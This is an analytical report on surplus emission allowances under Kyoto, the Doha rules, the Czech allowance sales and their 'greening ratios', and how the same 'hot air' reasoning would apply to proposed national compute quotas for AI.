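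Kollmuss gives the example of a country that emitted 1,500 tonnes in 1990 and accepts a target of 80 per cent of that level. Its allocation for the eight-year period is 1,500 × 0.80 × 8, or 9,600 allowances. It emitted an average of 1,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2010, so it keeps 8,000 allowances and cancels 1,600. It can no longer gain spare allowances by choosing a target above its current emissions. If it cuts emissions below 1,000 tonnes a year, it can still sell the allowances it no longer needs.

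The rule interacts oddly with the reserve. Suppose the country also has a large old surplus and its emissions rise. It can use old AAUs only for emissions above its original allocation of 9,600, even though it has only 8,000 allowances left. The table adds emission figures to the three cases that Kollmuss describes:

| | Target of 80%, emissions of 1,100 a year | Target of 80%, emissions of 1,300 a year | Target at the 2008–2010 level, emissions of 1,100 a year |
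| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original allocation | 9,600 | 9,600 | 8,000 |
| Cancelled | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| New allowances left | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Emissions over eight years | 8,800 | 10,400 | 8,800 |
| Old AAUs it may use | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Units it must buy | 800 | 1,600 | 0 |

If the country emits 1,100 tonnes a year, it is better off with the stricter target. It gets 8,000 new allowances under either target, but it can use its old surplus only under the stricter one. Governments therefore had a reason to give up a loose target, although the old surplus would then cover real emissions.

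The wording of the new paragraph left open whether "assigned amount" meant only a country's original allocation or also units it had carried over, a question raised in the UNFCCC's technical paper *Implications of the implementation of decisions* (2013). Kollmuss warned that, on the broader reading, the rule could also cancel the old surplus and make it impossible to add purchased units.

### Who would have lost allowances

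Kollmuss published estimates of the rule's effect by Johannes Gütschow of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research:

| Million tonnes | Average yearly emissions, 2008–2010 | New allocation per year | Cancelled over eight years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine | 390 | 706 | 2,532 |
| Kazakhstan | 255 | 342 | 695 |
| Belarus | 89 | 122 | 265 |
| Australia | 547 | 556 | 76 |
| European Union, jointly | 4,777 | 4,622 | 0 |

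Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus accounted for 98 per cent of the cancellations. The rule would have turned their combined surplus of 2.7 billion allowances in the second period into a shortfall of 0.8 billion, unless they cut emissions below the level expected without new policies.

The European Union lost no allowances because it applied the rule to its members as a group, and their joint target was about 3 per cent below their recent emissions. If the rule had applied to each member state separately, they would have had to cancel 2.7 billion allowances, including 0.72 billion in Romania and 0.44 billion in Poland. The joint approach was legally sound because the treaty allows countries to meet their targets together. But it also let Romania keep a loose allocation because Spain and Italy had tight ones, while Ukraine, with a similar economic history, had no partners whose tight allocations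 could offset its own.

Ukraine could also object to the choice of years, because 2008–2010 included a deep recession. Gütschow projected that Ukraine would emit 442 million tonnes a year in 2013–2020 without new policies, 13 per cent above the new limit. But if Ukraine had lowered its target from 76 to about 42 per cent of 1990 emissions, it could have covered the expected shortage of 417 million tonnes from its old surplus of 2.6 billion tonnes and kept most of that surplus.

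### The promises not to buy

Several governments attached political declarations to the Doha decision. Australia, Japan, Monaco and Norway said they would not buy AAUs carried over from the first period. Liechtenstein said it would not acquire or use them to meet its new target. Switzerland ruled out using old AAUs from other countries, which left it free to use its own.

Japan gave up nothing with its promise, because it had no second-period target and could not have traded the units anyway. Australia's promise mattered more. Gütschow projected that Australia would be 449 million allowances short, compared with 89 million for Norway and 51 million for Switzerland. The Australian delegation said that the surplus carried over could reach 7 billion tonnes and that unrestricted use of it would endanger efforts to cut emissions before 2020.

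Abdul Aziz and Raman list the European Union among the governments that refused to carry over old AAUs, but in its written declaration the EU said only that its climate legislation for 2013–2020 does not allow member states to use old AAUs to meet the EU's own targets. This was a description of existing law, which the EU could change. Kollmuss thought the question of using old AAUs might reopen if the EU raised its 2020 target from a 20 to a 30 per cent cut.

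The declaration also still allowed old AAUs to be used indirectly. Companies in the EU carbon market had saved about 2 billion EU allowances from 2008–2012, each backed by a first-period AAU. Kollmuss estimated that the Union might need up to 2 billion old AAUs to back these allowances in the next period. A power station could then use allowances saved before 2013 to emit more after 2013, even though no government had bought an AAU.

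The declarations and the trading rules together removed almost every possible buyer. The declarations were not binding under the treaty, but a breach would have been easy to notice because the purchase would have appeared in the registries.

### Property or a means of compliance

Ukraine used a footnote to its target in the amendment to demand full carry-over and reject any cancellation or limit on the use of its "legitimately acquired sovereign property". Russia and Belarus supported the protest, but the footnote states only Ukraine's position.

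If an AAU is property, a country still owns it after the commitment period ends, even without a new target. Other governments could not cancel it without the owner's consent, and it might have some use outside the Protocol. If an AAU is only a means of compliance, it has no purpose without a target. The Doha decision adds old AAUs to a country's second-period allocation, and Russia had no such allocation. Kollmuss reports that most governments saw AAUs as only a means of compliance.

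The property argument has some force. AAUs had serial numbers and owners, and buyers had paid hundreds of millions of euros for them. Countries that saved their surplus had also relied on rules that allowed unlimited carry-over. The new restrictions hurt the holders that had waited, since a government that had sold everything in 2009 would have kept the money.

But Ukraine got its surplus from a treaty formula, and the parties to a treaty can change how its units work in later periods. When governments agreed the detailed trading rules in 2001, they recorded that the Protocol had created no right, title or entitlement to emissions. This makes the claim of "sovereign property" hard to defend, though it does not settle whether the holders deserved compensation for a change of rules.

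Ownership would not have been worth much in any case. Even if Ukraine owned 2.6 billion AAUs, no other government had to count them towards a target. Russia seems to have accepted this in practice when it asked to carry over none of its surplus in 2015.

### An amendment that came into force on its last day

The conference adopted the restrictions on old AAUs as decisions, so they applied at once. Article 3.7ter and the new targets amended the treaty, so they needed acceptance by three quarters of its parties, or 144 countries. According to the UNFCCC, the Doha Amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the second commitment period.

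Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had warned after Doha that they might not ratify, and none of them had done so by that date. They therefore never received a second-period allocation, and Article 3.7ter never cancelled the 3.5 billion allowances they stood to lose. The climate may have been about as well protected as if they had joined and cancelled the units, but the treaty lost three countries' targets. Those targets would have constrained them only because of the new rule.

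The delay also meant that the restrictions had no units to apply to for most of the period. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets?* (2019) found that governments had not yet issued any second-period AAUs and that the limits on transfers had never operated. National registries still held 14.1 billion first-period AAUs, although this seems to include about 2 billion that Ukraine needed to cover its own past emissions. The lack of buyers probably did more than the treaty to keep these units out of use. The European Union, the largest potential buyer, was applying its own climate law, which did not accept them.

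Researchers disagreed about what would happen to the remaining units. Carbon Market Watch thought their status after 2020 was uncertain, because the Doha decision moved old AAUs into reserves without cancelling them. Climate Analytics' *Australia's proposed 'Kyoto carryover'* (2019), a study for the Australia Institute think tank, cited accounting rules that governments had since adopted. Under these rules, a country could not carry over units from its reserve again, and it had to cancel unused units after the deadline for meeting second-period targets.

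Climate Analytics has the stronger case on the text, at least for countries with a second-period target. There is no third period to carry the units into, and the deadline for meeting second-period targets passed in 2023. But a duty to cancel units does not by itself remove them from a registry. Russia's registry still held about 5.1 billion units in 2019, years after Russia had declined to carry them over.

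### Australia's plan to use its own surplus

Australia made the most serious attempt to use a Kyoto surplus after 2020. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which succeeded Kyoto's system of targets, it had promised to cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from the 2005 level by 2030. The government proposed to count its "overachievement" in both Kyoto periods towards this target. In December 2019 it put the total at 411 million tonnes. Most of this came from the second period, since Australia had only 128 million AAUs and 22 million project credits left from the first.

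Climate Analytics calculated that the plan would reduce the promised cut from 26 to 13.9 per cent. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. Australia measures its total emissions from 2021 to 2030 against a budget. Suppose emissions change in a straight line over those ten years. If the level in 2030 is one tonne higher, emissions can be 0.1 tonnes higher in 2021, 0.2 tonnes higher in 2022 and so on, which adds up to 5.5 tonnes:

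411 million ÷ 5.5 ≈ 75 million tonnes

That is about 12 per cent of Australia's 2005 emissions, so the 26 per cent cut shrinks to about 14 per cent. Government projections at the time showed emissions falling to 16 per cent below the 2005 level under existing policies. Australia could therefore have met its target on paper without any new policies.

The plan could be defended on principle, because a country that gets no credit for beating a target has less reason to do more than the minimum. At Doha, Australia had promised not to buy other countries' AAUs, but it had also said that governments deserved recognition for meeting their targets. The promise did not cover Australia's own surplus, so the plan did not break it.

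But much of the surplus did not come from extra effort. The special rule on deforestation had raised Australia's base-year emissions by about 24 per cent, so Australia met its first-period target of 108 per cent of base-year emissions even though its emissions excluding land use averaged 28 per cent above the 1990 level. Its second-period target required a cut of only 0.5 per cent.

The plan also conflicted with the Doha rules, which let Australia take old AAUs out of its reserve only if it missed its second-period target. The plan assumed that Australia would beat that target. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement are also separate treaties, and Climate Analytics argued that moving units from one to the other would require a decision by all parties to the Paris Agreement, which small island states and the poorest countries would block.

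Stopping Australia from counting the tonnes in its own accounts would have been harder. The Paris Agreement's detailed accounting guidance becomes compulsory only with each country's second target. For its first target, Australia had to explain its method and show that it avoided double counting, but no international body could correct its calculations.

Political pressure and better projections led Australia to give up the carry-over. In December 2020 Prime Minister Scott Morrison told Pacific island leaders that Australia expected to meet its 2030 target without it. New projections had by then narrowed the gap between expected emissions and the target, which made the concession easier. In 2022 a new government raised the target to a 43 per cent cut.

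### Old and new surpluses under the Paris Agreement

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement's trading rules in Glasgow in November 2021. A traded reduction must represent emission cuts or removals from 2021 onwards, which excludes AAUs. However, countries may count some older credits from the Clean Development Mechanism towards their first Paris target if the project was registered in 2013 or later.

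The larger risk now comes from new targets. Each country chooses its own target under the Paris Agreement and can set it above the emissions it would have had anyway. Carbon Market Watch reported estimates of 18.7 billion to 28.3 billion tonnes of hot air in the targets for 2021–2030, across 50 to 73 countries. Russia had the largest share, about a fifth. The range is wide because the targets are vague and the emissions forecasts are uncertain. Even the lower figure exceeds the whole Kyoto surplus, although it covers ten years and many more countries.

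Unlike under Kyoto, these countries do not receive a stock of allowances to sell. When a country sells a reduction, it must add the same quantity to its own emissions account, so that only the buyer can count the reduction towards a target. Suppose a country has a target of 100 tonnes and would emit 80 without any climate policy. If it sells 20 tonnes of false reductions, its account rises to 100 and it still meets its target. The buyer emits 20 tonnes more, so total emissions rise by 20. False project credits from countries with a Kyoto surplus also raised total emissions in this way.

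The Glasgow rules are meant to prevent this by requiring traded reductions to be "real, verified and additional", with baselines below business as usual. A country should therefore not be able to sell a bare surplus, which is all an AAU was. But in trades arranged directly between governments, the two sides judge the quality of the reductions, and no international body has to approve the sale in advance. Carbon Market Watch had proposed stricter rules that would have stopped countries with targets above business as usual from selling the resulting surplus to countries with tighter targets, or from saving it for later targets. The Glasgow rules contain no general ban on sales by countries with loose targets.

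The Paris Agreement also has no equivalent of Article 3.7ter. It asks each country to make successive targets more ambitious but does not cancel any part of a target that exceeds recent emissions. Russia's target for 2035, which President Vladimir Putin set in August 2025, allows emissions of 65 to 67 per cent of the 1990 level after subtracting the carbon that forests absorb. In 2008, Russia's emissions were already about 67 per cent of the 1990 level before that subtraction.

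## The Czech Republic: sales tied to home renovation under Kyoto and under EU law

The Czech Republic has sold surplus allowances twice, first under the Kyoto Protocol and later under an EU law that gives each member state a yearly emissions limit. Both times it promised to spend the money on energy efficiency in buildings, mostly homes. Saving a tonne of emissions cost about the same in both cases, but buyers paid around €9 per unit in 2009 and 2010 and €1 in 2022.

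### The Kyoto sales

The most detailed account of the first sales is Sehoř's *Prodej přebytku jednotek přiděleného množství emisí* (2011), an audit for the Czech Supreme Audit Office. The Czech Republic had received about 900 million AAUs and expected a surplus of roughly 150 million. The environment ministry kept 45 million as a reserve, set aside 5 million for Joint Implementation and offered 100 million for sale. By the end of 2010 it had signed eleven contracts for 85.75 million AAUs and earned 19.5 billion koruna, about €780 million.

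Most of these AAUs went to Japan. The Japanese government agreed to buy 40 million in March 2009, and the trading company Mitsui agreed to buy another 20 million that September, according to Reuters' *Czechs sell 20 mln CO2 credits to Japan's Mitsui* (2009). Mitsui later bought 2.5 million more, and Austria and Spain were among the other early buyers, according to Radio Prague International's *Environment ministry agrees to sell 2.5 million carbon emission credits to Japan*. IISD (2011) reported that the World Bank bought 2.6 million in October 2011 for a Spanish and an Italian carbon fund. That purchase brought total Czech sales to 90.1 million.

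The Czech Republic sold about seven times as many AAUs as Hungary. Timing probably helped, since the Czech Republic had agreed to sell at least 60 million before the Copenhagen conference, and demand for Hungary's units collapsed afterward. Czech law directed the revenue to the State Environmental Fund, which could spend it only on cutting emissions.

### Green Savings

The fund spent the money through the Green Savings programme, which opened in April 2009. It offered grants for insulation, renewable heating and new "passive" houses, which need very little heating. The ministry had expected up to 250,000 applications, but too few people applied at first, so it opened the programme to owners of prefabricated concrete blocks of flats in September 2009 and to public buildings in mid-2010.

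The two new groups submitted fewer than 7 per cent of all applications but asked for almost half of the money requested. By 22 September 2010 the ministry could see that the requests exceeded its revenue and were growing by 400 million koruna a week, but it waited five weeks to close the programme and gave the public five days' notice. By then it had received 78,774 applications for nearly 30 billion koruna. The minister had approved 35,433 of them by the end of the year.

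The buyers' contracts required the fund to inspect at least 5 per cent of the supported projects. By the end of 2010 it had carried out 21 inspections, equal to 0.06 per cent of the approved applications. It had also paid in full for a computer system that could not calculate emission savings, although the supplier had agreed to include that function. The ministry's forecasts of total savings ranged from 11.7 million to 18.2 million tonnes. Only two contracts, both with the same buyer, contained a binding target.

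### What the grants saved

The auditors had estimates of emission savings for 55,099 applications. Together these projects would save 582,000 tonnes a year, or 8.73 million tonnes over the fifteen years that the programme counted. The grants would cost 1,594 koruna per tonne, while an AAU had sold for about 225 koruna. The greening ratio was therefore 0.14, or one tonne saved for every seven AAUs sold. At that cost, spending the entire revenue would save about 12 million tonnes, compared with 85.75 million AAUs sold.

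The fund could have cut more emissions with the same money. In 2009, grants for insulation cost 5.5 times as much per tonne as grants for renewable heating, and grants for passive houses cost 23 times as much. If the fund had spent everything on renewable heating at the 2009 cost, the ratio would have been about 0.53. There may not have been enough such projects, but the fund did not compare costs and accepted any home that met the technical rules.

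The auditors did not test whether owners would have done the work without a grant, though some of their findings are relevant. Grants covered 63 per cent of the cost of insulation, enough to change many owners' minds, but only 14 per cent of the cost of a passive house. Nearly 60 per cent of the family houses were larger than average, so many of their owners could perhaps have paid for the work themselves. An older state programme of grants for renewable energy ended in 2009, the year Green Savings began, so some of the Kyoto money may have replaced spending from the state budget, a problem that also made Ukraine's spending hard to judge.

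The ratio of 0.14 is therefore probably too high for the fifteen years it covers, although counting thirty years of savings would double it.

The programme may also have had a political effect that the ratio leaves out. Sunderland (2019), in *Learning from the Czech Republic on using EU ETS revenues*, reports that its popularity persuaded the next government to keep paying for renovations. Since 2014 a successor, New Green Savings, has used revenue from auctions in the EU carbon market, and by 2018 it had given more than €350 million to 32,357 projects. But Sunderland also cites a Czech government strategy estimating that every €1 million spent on renovating buildings returns €0.97 million to €1.21 million to public budgets. If that is right, the government had a good reason to fund renovations even without selling allowances.

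### Yearly allowances under EU law

EU law gives each member state a yearly limit on most emissions outside the EU carbon market, including those from transport, buildings, farming and waste. The limit is divided into annual emission allocations (AEAs) of one tonne each. The Effort Sharing Decision set these limits for 2013 to 2020, and the Effort Sharing Regulation sets them for 2021 to 2030. A member state that emits less than its limit can sell the difference to another. Richer countries have stricter targets. By 2030, for example, Germany must cut these emissions by 50 per cent from the 2005 level and Bulgaria by 10 per cent, according to the German research institute Öko-Institut.

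Governments rarely traded AEAs at first. A European Commission letter published by the transparency website FragDenStaat mentions only one case, in which Malta bought from Bulgaria. Then Germany missed its targets, mainly because of transport and buildings. *Germany must buy 22 mio CO2 allocations following EU climate target miss* (Amelang, 2021) reported in October 2021 that the country was expected to need 22 million AEAs. The number fell to 11.37 million once the EU had confirmed the emissions data.

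Germany bought these in equal shares from the Czech Republic, Bulgaria and Hungary, at €1 per unit. The purchase cost €13.5 million including German value added tax, according to the Bundesregierung's *Übersicht nach § 7 Absatz 2 des Bundes-Klimaschutzgesetzes* (2025), a government report to parliament. Hungary promised to spend its proceeds on electric buses and Bulgaria on schools and other public buildings, according to BMWK's *Germany acquires emission allowances for failures to meet climate targets* (2022), a statement by the German economy ministry. State Secretary Sven Giegold, who signed the contracts, called the purchase a "slap in the face" for the previous government's climate policy and admitted that Germany was "getting off lightly".

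The purchase could not change German emissions in 2019 and 2020, the years it covered. But a country that misses its target without buying AEAs faces corrective action under EU law. If Germany would otherwise have had to make up the shortfall with deeper cuts later, the sale raised its future emissions.

### The contract with Germany

The released copy of the Czech Republic and Germany's *Agreement for the Purchase of Annual Emission Allocation Units* (2022) shows the volume and price, though names and bank details are blacked out. Germany bought 3,789,668 AEAs, with an option on another 7,579,336 at the same price. Together, these equal Germany's total need, so it could have bought everything from the Czech Republic if the other two deals had failed.

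The Czech government had to spend the money on New Green Savings within five years. It also guaranteed that no law already required the programme, that the emission cuts went beyond business as usual, and that the money would not replace its own funding commitments. An independent auditor checks the spending every year, and the final report is due by November 2027. Germany can demand misused money back within a month, and an arbitrator in Vienna settles disputes. Japan's agreement with Ukraine had provided only for "mutual consultations". But as in the Kyoto deals, the buyer received its units before the seller spent anything, and Germany could keep them even if the Czech government broke the contract.

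The guarantee of additional spending is hard to verify. The money could go only to applications already waiting for funds in October 2022. There were 37,891 of them, asking for €351.7 million, about 93 times what Germany paid. These households would probably have received their grants anyway. When another source of money for the programme ran out in 2023, the government added more from the Modernisation Fund, which is financed by EU carbon-market auctions, to avoid turning applicants away (SFŽP ČR, *Zpráva o hospodaření Státního fondu životního prostředí ČR za rok 2024*, the State Environmental Fund's annual report, 2025). Germany's €3.79 million, about 95 million koruna, was 0.4 per cent of the 24.3 billion koruna that New Green Savings paid out from the Modernisation Fund alone in 2024.

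### The two greening ratios

The contract lists the grants and expected savings for the waiting applications, which makes it possible to estimate a greening ratio in the same way as for the Kyoto sales. The table uses 25 koruna to the euro, the rate in both documents, and does not adjust for inflation:

| | Kyoto sales, 2009–2010 | Sale to Germany, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units sold (million) | 85.75 | 3.79 |
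| Average price (€) | 9 | 1 |
| Grant per tonne of yearly saving (€): | | |
| Insulation | 1,412 | 1,182 |
| New passive houses | 5,901 | 7,229 |
| Renewable heating or new heat source | 255 | 239 |
| Solar systems | not listed separately | 1,321 |
| All measures | 956 | 953 |
| Greening ratio over 15 years | 0.14 | 0.016 |

The average cost of cutting emissions by one tonne a year was almost identical, partly by chance, because the mix of projects had changed. The number of tonnes saved per unit sold was nine times lower in 2022 because the price per unit was nine times lower. Germany's payment for 3.8 million AEAs would save about 60,000 tonnes over fifteen years. If the Czech government used the full €500,000 that the contract allowed for reports, audits and publicity, the savings would fall to about 52,000 tonnes. The price would have had to be about €64 per unit to cut one tonne for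 each unit sold.

Even 0.016 is a generous estimate, because the contract counts all the savings from each project although the grants cover at most half the eligible costs. Solar systems account for almost half of the listed savings, and those that produce electricity may do little to lower total emissions, for the same reason as Hungary's light bulbs. Without the solar savings, the ratio would be about 0.008.

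The contract with Germany had better safeguards than most Kyoto deals, and the Czech fund had more than a decade of experience by then. At a price of €1 per unit, these advantages could make little difference to the climate.

### Hot air or earned

Whether the Czech surplus of 2020 was hot air depends on what the country would have emitted without climate policy. The Effort Sharing Decision let it emit 9 per cent more in 2020 than in 2005, whereas Germany had to cut its emissions by 14 per cent. The looser target was meant to give a poorer country room for economic growth.

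A rough check is to compare the surplus with the savings from known policies. The contract required the Czech Republic to have at least 11.4 million spare AEAs. The Czech environment ministry, MŽP, credits New Green Savings with cutting emissions by about 1.35 million tonnes a year. At that rate, the programme would have needed more than eight years to free 11.4 million AEAs, but it started only in 2014 and grew gradually. The ministry's figure is also too high for this comparison, because it must include savings at power stations, which do not free any AEAs. It implies a saving of 159 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of energy, while burning coal in a home boiler releases only about 95.

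Most of the surplus was therefore probably hot air, though this is less clear than for the Kyoto surplus. Other policies, such as EU fuel-efficiency standards for cars, also lowered emissions, and the pandemic reduced traffic in 2020.

In defence of the sale, Czech renovations may have earned at least as many units as the 3.8 million Germany bought. But Japan and the other Kyoto buyers had already paid for the cuts from the Green Savings programme, to compensate for their own purchases. Those cuts could have reached 4.7 million tonnes between 2013 and 2020 if all the projects with estimated savings went ahead. The Czech Republic may thus have sold Germany a surplus that the first sale had helped to create.

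### Trade before 2030

Germany bought no AEAs in 2023 or 2024. It did not need any, because its emissions from 2021 to 2023 were 51.9 million tonnes below its limits. In 2024 they were 4.4 million tonnes above the limit, according to provisional figures, which left a surplus of about 47 million tonnes.

The cushion is unlikely to last. Germany's limit falls by about 21 million tonnes a year, while its emissions fell by an average of only 10 million a year between 2021 and 2024. If both trends continued until 2030, Germany would be about 213 million AEAs short after using up its cushion, nearly nineteen times what it bought in 2022. This is a rough extrapolation, and the EU is recalculating the limits for 2026 to 2030, but it suggests that Germany will be a large buyer unless its emissions fall much faster. Austria may need to buy too, and its finance ministry (BMF) studied the options in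 *Strategische Flexibilitäten zur Zielerreichung Österreichs im ESR* (2023).

Countries with mild targets, such as Bulgaria, are the most likely sellers, but a mild target does not guarantee a surplus. Bulgaria was one of the countries that exceeded their limits for 2020, and it could presumably sell to Germany only because it had saved units from earlier years.

There is no clear sign yet that sellers are holding back. Germany's lack of purchases is weak evidence about supply, since it had units to spare. But sellers have more reason to wait now than in 2022, when the trading period was already over and spare AEAs had few other uses, so even €1 was worth taking. Governments can now save units for later years of the current period, when their own limits will be tighter and Germany may pay more. Germany has the same reason to keep its spare units. Confirmed emissions data arrive about two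 years late, so buyers will not know their exact needs for 2021 to 2025 until around 2027.

The recalculation should also reduce the supply of hot air. The EU is basing the new limits partly on what each country emitted in 2021 to 2023, much as Article 3.7ter tied Kyoto allocations to recent emissions. A country whose emissions had already fallen will start from a lower limit and have fewer units to sell, whether the fall came from a recession or from real effort to cut emissions, although the 2030 targets stay the same.

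## Compute quotas: which states would have some to spare, and would they sell?

Governments have traded surplus emission allowances under both the Kyoto Protocol and EU law, but no government has held a compute quota. The proposals that most resemble a carbon market would give tradable allowances to companies, and the draft treaties between states set limits that nobody could trade. The nearest case, US caps on each country's chip imports, never took practical effect. The evidence on whether states would sell spare quotas is therefore indirect and comes mostly from Kyoto.

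### Permits for companies, bans for states

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), the economist Christoph proposed tradable permits for large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes and cap the compute available for them in each period. Developers would need permits for the compute they use, and independent evaluations of their safeguards would raise or lower the number. For example, a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits for 100 units of compute, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150.

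Developers could sell permits to one another, but governments would have no surplus to sell. Governments would instead earn money by auctioning permits, and Christoph suggests spending part of it on audits and safety evaluation in countries that lack them. Poorer countries could then benefit from the cap without receiving quotas they can't use.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, are more concerned with energy use and competition than with safety. They would give large AI companies free yearly allowances of electricity for running models for customers. Training would stay outside the cap, because they fear that a limit on all compute would harm research. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later years. Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways to calculate a company's allowances:

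grandfathering: allowances = past use × reduction factor

benchmarking: allowances = computation done × standard power per unit of computation × adjustment factor

They prefer benchmarking because it rewards efficiency. Suppose the standard is 1 unit of power per unit of computation and the adjustment factor is 1. A company that does 100 units of computation receives 100 allowances. If it needs only 70 units of power, it has 30 allowances to sell. This surplus is earned if the scheme made the company more efficient; otherwise it is hot air. A company that computes more also receives more allowances, so this formula does not fix the total number of allowances in advance.

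Bornstein and Bedi also model how much a company would compute. They assume that more computation improves performance, with diminishing returns, and that each operation has a constant cost. The company's best choice is

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where x is the computation it does, a is the cost per operation, b is the price of an allowance and k describes how quickly the returns diminish. Without trading, b is zero. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the company cuts its use from 1 to 0.5. If it holds 0.2 allowances it buys 0.3, and if it holds 2 it sells 1.5.

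The formula does not include the size of the free allocation, so in this model a generous quota brings in money without changing how much its holder computes. But the model assumes that companies can sell any quantity at a fixed price, which the Kyoto sellers certainly could not do. It also assumes that sellers do not care who the buyer is, though a government probably would.

Draft treaties between states would limit individual training runs instead of giving each state a total allowance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to be in a monitored facility. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft that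 Andrea Miotti helped to write, would also ban systems above 10^24 operations and would regulate those above 10^21. Under such rules, a state that trains no models has no unused allowance to sell.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two include caps on chip production, but the measures the paper lists include neither national compute quotas nor a market for them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a "Compute Pause Button", centres on a threshold for training runs rather than national quotas. No published proposal seems to give states tradable quotas. A production cap could still lead to them, since governments would have to decide who gets the limited supply of chips, and national shares are an obvious way to do that.

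### The American ceilings of 2025

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closest to national quotas. Companies from the United States and eighteen close partners, such as Japan and Germany, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost entirely barred from buying them. Every other country, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy*, 2025), had the same ceiling on its purchases. A government could get its ceiling doubled by giving the United States security assurances.

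The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a score for computing speed. The figures below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, with approximate conversions into H100s:

| Limit | TPP (million) | H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| Country with security assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
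| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that small orders did not count against a country's ceiling. Approved companies had separate limits, and their chips did not count either, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. By 2027 a single approved company could therefore have held six times as many chips as the host country's ceiling. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the Emirati company G42 as an example of a firm that could have applied for approval. To be approved, such a firm would have had to accept American security standards and promise not to use the chips for human rights abuses.

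A uniform ceiling would have constrained only some countries. At Bornstein and Bedi's price of $30,000 per H100, 50,000 chips cost $1.5 billion. They need roughly 50 megawatts of power, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio. Saudi Arabia could have filled its allocation with one large project, while many poor countries would have left almost all of theirs unused.

Countries with unused room under their ceilings could not have sold it. Their governments held no units to sell, because the American agency simply kept a running total of the licences it had granted against each ceiling. The agency's explanation of the allocations includes no way to transfer unused room to another country. Chips that were resold or moved out of a country stopped counting against its ceiling, but if they went to another country with a ceiling, they counted against that one instead.

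A market would also have defeated the purpose of the ceilings, which was to let countries develop AI models "short of the frontier". The ceilings of a hundred countries add up to 5 million H100s. If one government could have bought most of those allowances, its companies could have assembled far more chips than the agency wanted any of these countries to have. A country that wanted more compute had to bargain with Washington.

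Nobody found out how countries would have behaved under the ceilings. Most requirements would have applied from mid-May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed several possible replacements, including using chip exports as leverage in separate deals with individual governments.

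By late 2026, a series of controls on particular sales and customers had followed. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the United States began to consider some chip exports to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Among other conditions, exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply, according to the Federal Register (2026). A draft rule from March would have simplified exports of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*.

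Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes further licence requirements that the government introduced in November for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Data centres also need a licence to use such chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. These measures depend on who buys and uses the chips rather than on a total for each country.

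### Where the compute is

The United States controlled about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million, or 5.5 per cent of the total, to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

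Broader measures show how little compute poorer countries have. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 97 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers in June 2025. In 2024 the United States had about 20,000 times as many secure internet servers per person as low-income countries. Ordinary servers are a poor guide to AI chips, but a country with hardly any servers is unlikely to have many AI chips.

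These figures also mix ownership with location. An American company's data centre in Malaysia could count towards either country's share. A quota based on location would favour countries that host foreign data centres, and one based on ownership would favour the United States.

### How the sharing rule creates the surplus

Suppose governments capped the world's AI compute at its present level, 100 units, and divided it into national quotas. The table uses 75 units for the United States and 6 for China, and gives the remaining 19 to everyone else. The two shares come from different counts, so they are only a rough guide. A positive difference is a spare quota:

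| | United States | China | All others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present use | 75 | 6 | 19 |
| Quota by present use | 75 | 6 | 19 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quota by population | 4 | 17 | 79 |
| Difference | −71 | +11 | +60 |
| Equal quota for each of 193 states | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99 |
| Difference | −74.5 | −5.5 | +80 |

Quotas based on present use would leave no country with a surplus, and a cap below present use would leave every country short from the start. Equal shares per person or per state would give a huge surplus to countries that use little compute. The "all others" figures combine rich countries with many data centres, which would need to buy, and the remaining countries, most of which could sell. If quotas were shared by population, the biggest sellers would be large countries with little AI infrastructure for their size, while equal shares per state would favour small and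 poor countries.

Nearly all of this surplus would be hot air in the Kyoto sense, because a country with few chips, few engineers and too little electricity would have stayed below its quota even without a cap. Its government could answer, as Russia did about its Kyoto target, that the quota gives it room to grow. This argument might be stronger for compute than it was for emissions, since many countries are only starting to build data centres.

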